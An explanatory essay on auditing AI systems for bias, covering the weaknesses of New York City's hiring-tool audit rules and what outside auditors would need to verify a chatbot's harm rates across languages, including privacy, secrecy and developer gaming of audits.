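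In DCWP's example, 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the only one below 0.8 among the 14 combinations of sex and race. Under this exception, an auditor could leave that ratio out because these women make up just 0.7% of the applicants.

Caution is statistically justified because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But an estimate's reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the total. In an audit of a million applicants, the rule would let an auditor leave out a group of 19,000. A minimum number of applicants per group would have dealt with the statistical problem without excluding such groups.

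In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for Eticas, a company that sells such audits, recommend dropping the 2% exception. They note that several racial categories make up less than 2% of New York's population, so the exception removes some of the people the law should protect. They also say that companies can use any dataset from any place or period. This overstates the problem. DCWP's rules generally require data from actual use of the tool, though they don't specify where or how recently the employer must have collected it.

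In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits. Auditors had often used the 2% exception to leave out the ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Three quarters of the audit reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest didn't make the source clear. Some of the test data had little to do with real hiring. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

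Employers may also pool their data with that of other companies that use the same tool. This gives small groups larger samples, but it can hide one employer's results in an average over many. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

Missing information about applicants was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If a group has a known applicants, s of them selected, and x people of unknown race or sex might all belong to it, its selection rate could be anywhere between

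s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

DCWP's example has 250 people in the unknown category, so the selection rate for Native American women could be anywhere from 2.6% to 96%, while the rate for white men, with 412 known applicants, could be between 32% and 70%. The extremes are unlikely because the unknown applicants almost certainly come from many groups. Across the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones.

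New York's experience also shows that a legal duty to audit achieves little without enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found enforcement of the law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

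### What an auditor of a chatbot would need

Auditing a chatbot is easier in one respect, because anyone who can use it can send it test prompts. Speakers of language C could measure the harm rate for prompts in C without the developer's help. But they couldn't find out how much weight the developer gives to C, or whether the developer's published average is correct.

| Question | What the auditor needs | Who has it |
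|---|---|---|
| Is the harm rate in a named group below 1%? | At least 299 prompts from the group and reliable judges | Anyone with access to the model |
| Does the model harm a group that nobody has named? | Many judged responses, with details of the prompts or users | Outsiders for test prompts, the developer for real use |
| Is the published average correct? | The test prompts, responses, verdicts and weights | The developer |
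| Do the weights match actual use? | The numbers of prompts and users in each group | The developer |
| Did the model improve, or did the mix of prompts change? | Past and present rates and weights for each group | The developer |

Even a few published numbers would help outsiders estimate the harm rate in a single language. If the developer of the three-language model published only its average harm rate of 0.955% and each language's share, outsiders could work out that the rate in C is at most 95.5%. If it also published the rate in A, that maximum would fall to 48%. With the rate in B as well, they could calculate that the rate in C is exactly 40%. But if the developer rounded the average to 1.0%, the rate in C could be anywhere from about 40% to 50%, even with the rates in A and B known.

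Separate results are of little use without sample sizes. A developer might truthfully report no harmful responses in language C after testing ten prompts, but the harm rate could still be as high as 26%. The same result from 299 prompts would rule out rates above 1%.

The choice of prompts matters as much as their number, because a certificate covers only the kind of prompts the auditor tested. People from the group are more likely to know what its members ask. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that well-known audits concentrate on high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection. The study instead sampled everyday activities and examined whether the size of a disparity matched what people considered important. An audit in language C could likewise let speakers of C choose the topics, and use a separate random sample to estimate how common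 each problem is.

Auditors also need to know when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose C's share of prompts falls from 1% to 0.5% and A's rises by the same amount, while the harm rate in C rises from 40% to 60%. The average falls from 0.955% to 0.86%, so the model appears safer although it has become more dangerous in C. To detect this, outsiders need the old prompt shares and harm rates as well as the new ones. In New York, some employers and auditors posted new audits over old ones at the same web address, erasing the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a new address for each audit and a public archive run by the regulator.

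### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

Developers have good reasons not to give auditors users' conversations, which may reveal illnesses, crimes or private relationships. They can instead share only anonymised patterns, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Transluce after searching real chats. But to check the developers' averages, an auditor would also need to know how often each pattern occurred, and would have to trust the companies' searches or repeat them independently.

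Counts reveal much less about users than conversations do. The number of prompts in a widely spoken language identifies nobody, but a count of suicidal messages in a very rare language might identify someone. Developers could withhold the smallest counts, but that would hide the same groups as New York's 2% exception. It would be safer for the auditor to analyse the data on the developer's computers and take away only the results. The auditor would still need a way to tell who belongs to which group, and for traits such as disability might have to rely on volunteers, who may differ from other users.

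Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, since an auditor doesn't need to know everything about a system. In Kearns and colleagues' formal version of an audit, the auditor sees people's protected attributes, the decisions and the true outcomes, but not the other inputs, which may be proprietary. Developers could also publish ranges instead of exact shares. If a language makes up 3% to 5% of prompts, a 1% limit on the average harm rate guarantees that the rate for that language is at most 33%. This bound is looser than the 25% from an exact share of 4%, but a competitor would learn little from the range.

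Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer that knows the test prompts can train its model on them, so auditors should keep them secret and replace them regularly. If small groups are exempt, a developer could also divide language C into regional groups small enough to qualify. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the groups before seeing any results, but should still be able to add groups found in a later search.

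Most audits also rely on data from the company being audited. DCWP's rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but an independent auditor can still receive misleading data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators choose a small share of audited systems at random and run them alongside the developers and auditors to verify the data. If regulators checked 5% of systems each year, and a full check always exposed false data, they would have a 23% chance of catching a company that cheated every year for five years. At 10%, the chance would be 41%. Even then, a company might decide cheating was worth the risk unless the penalty was large.
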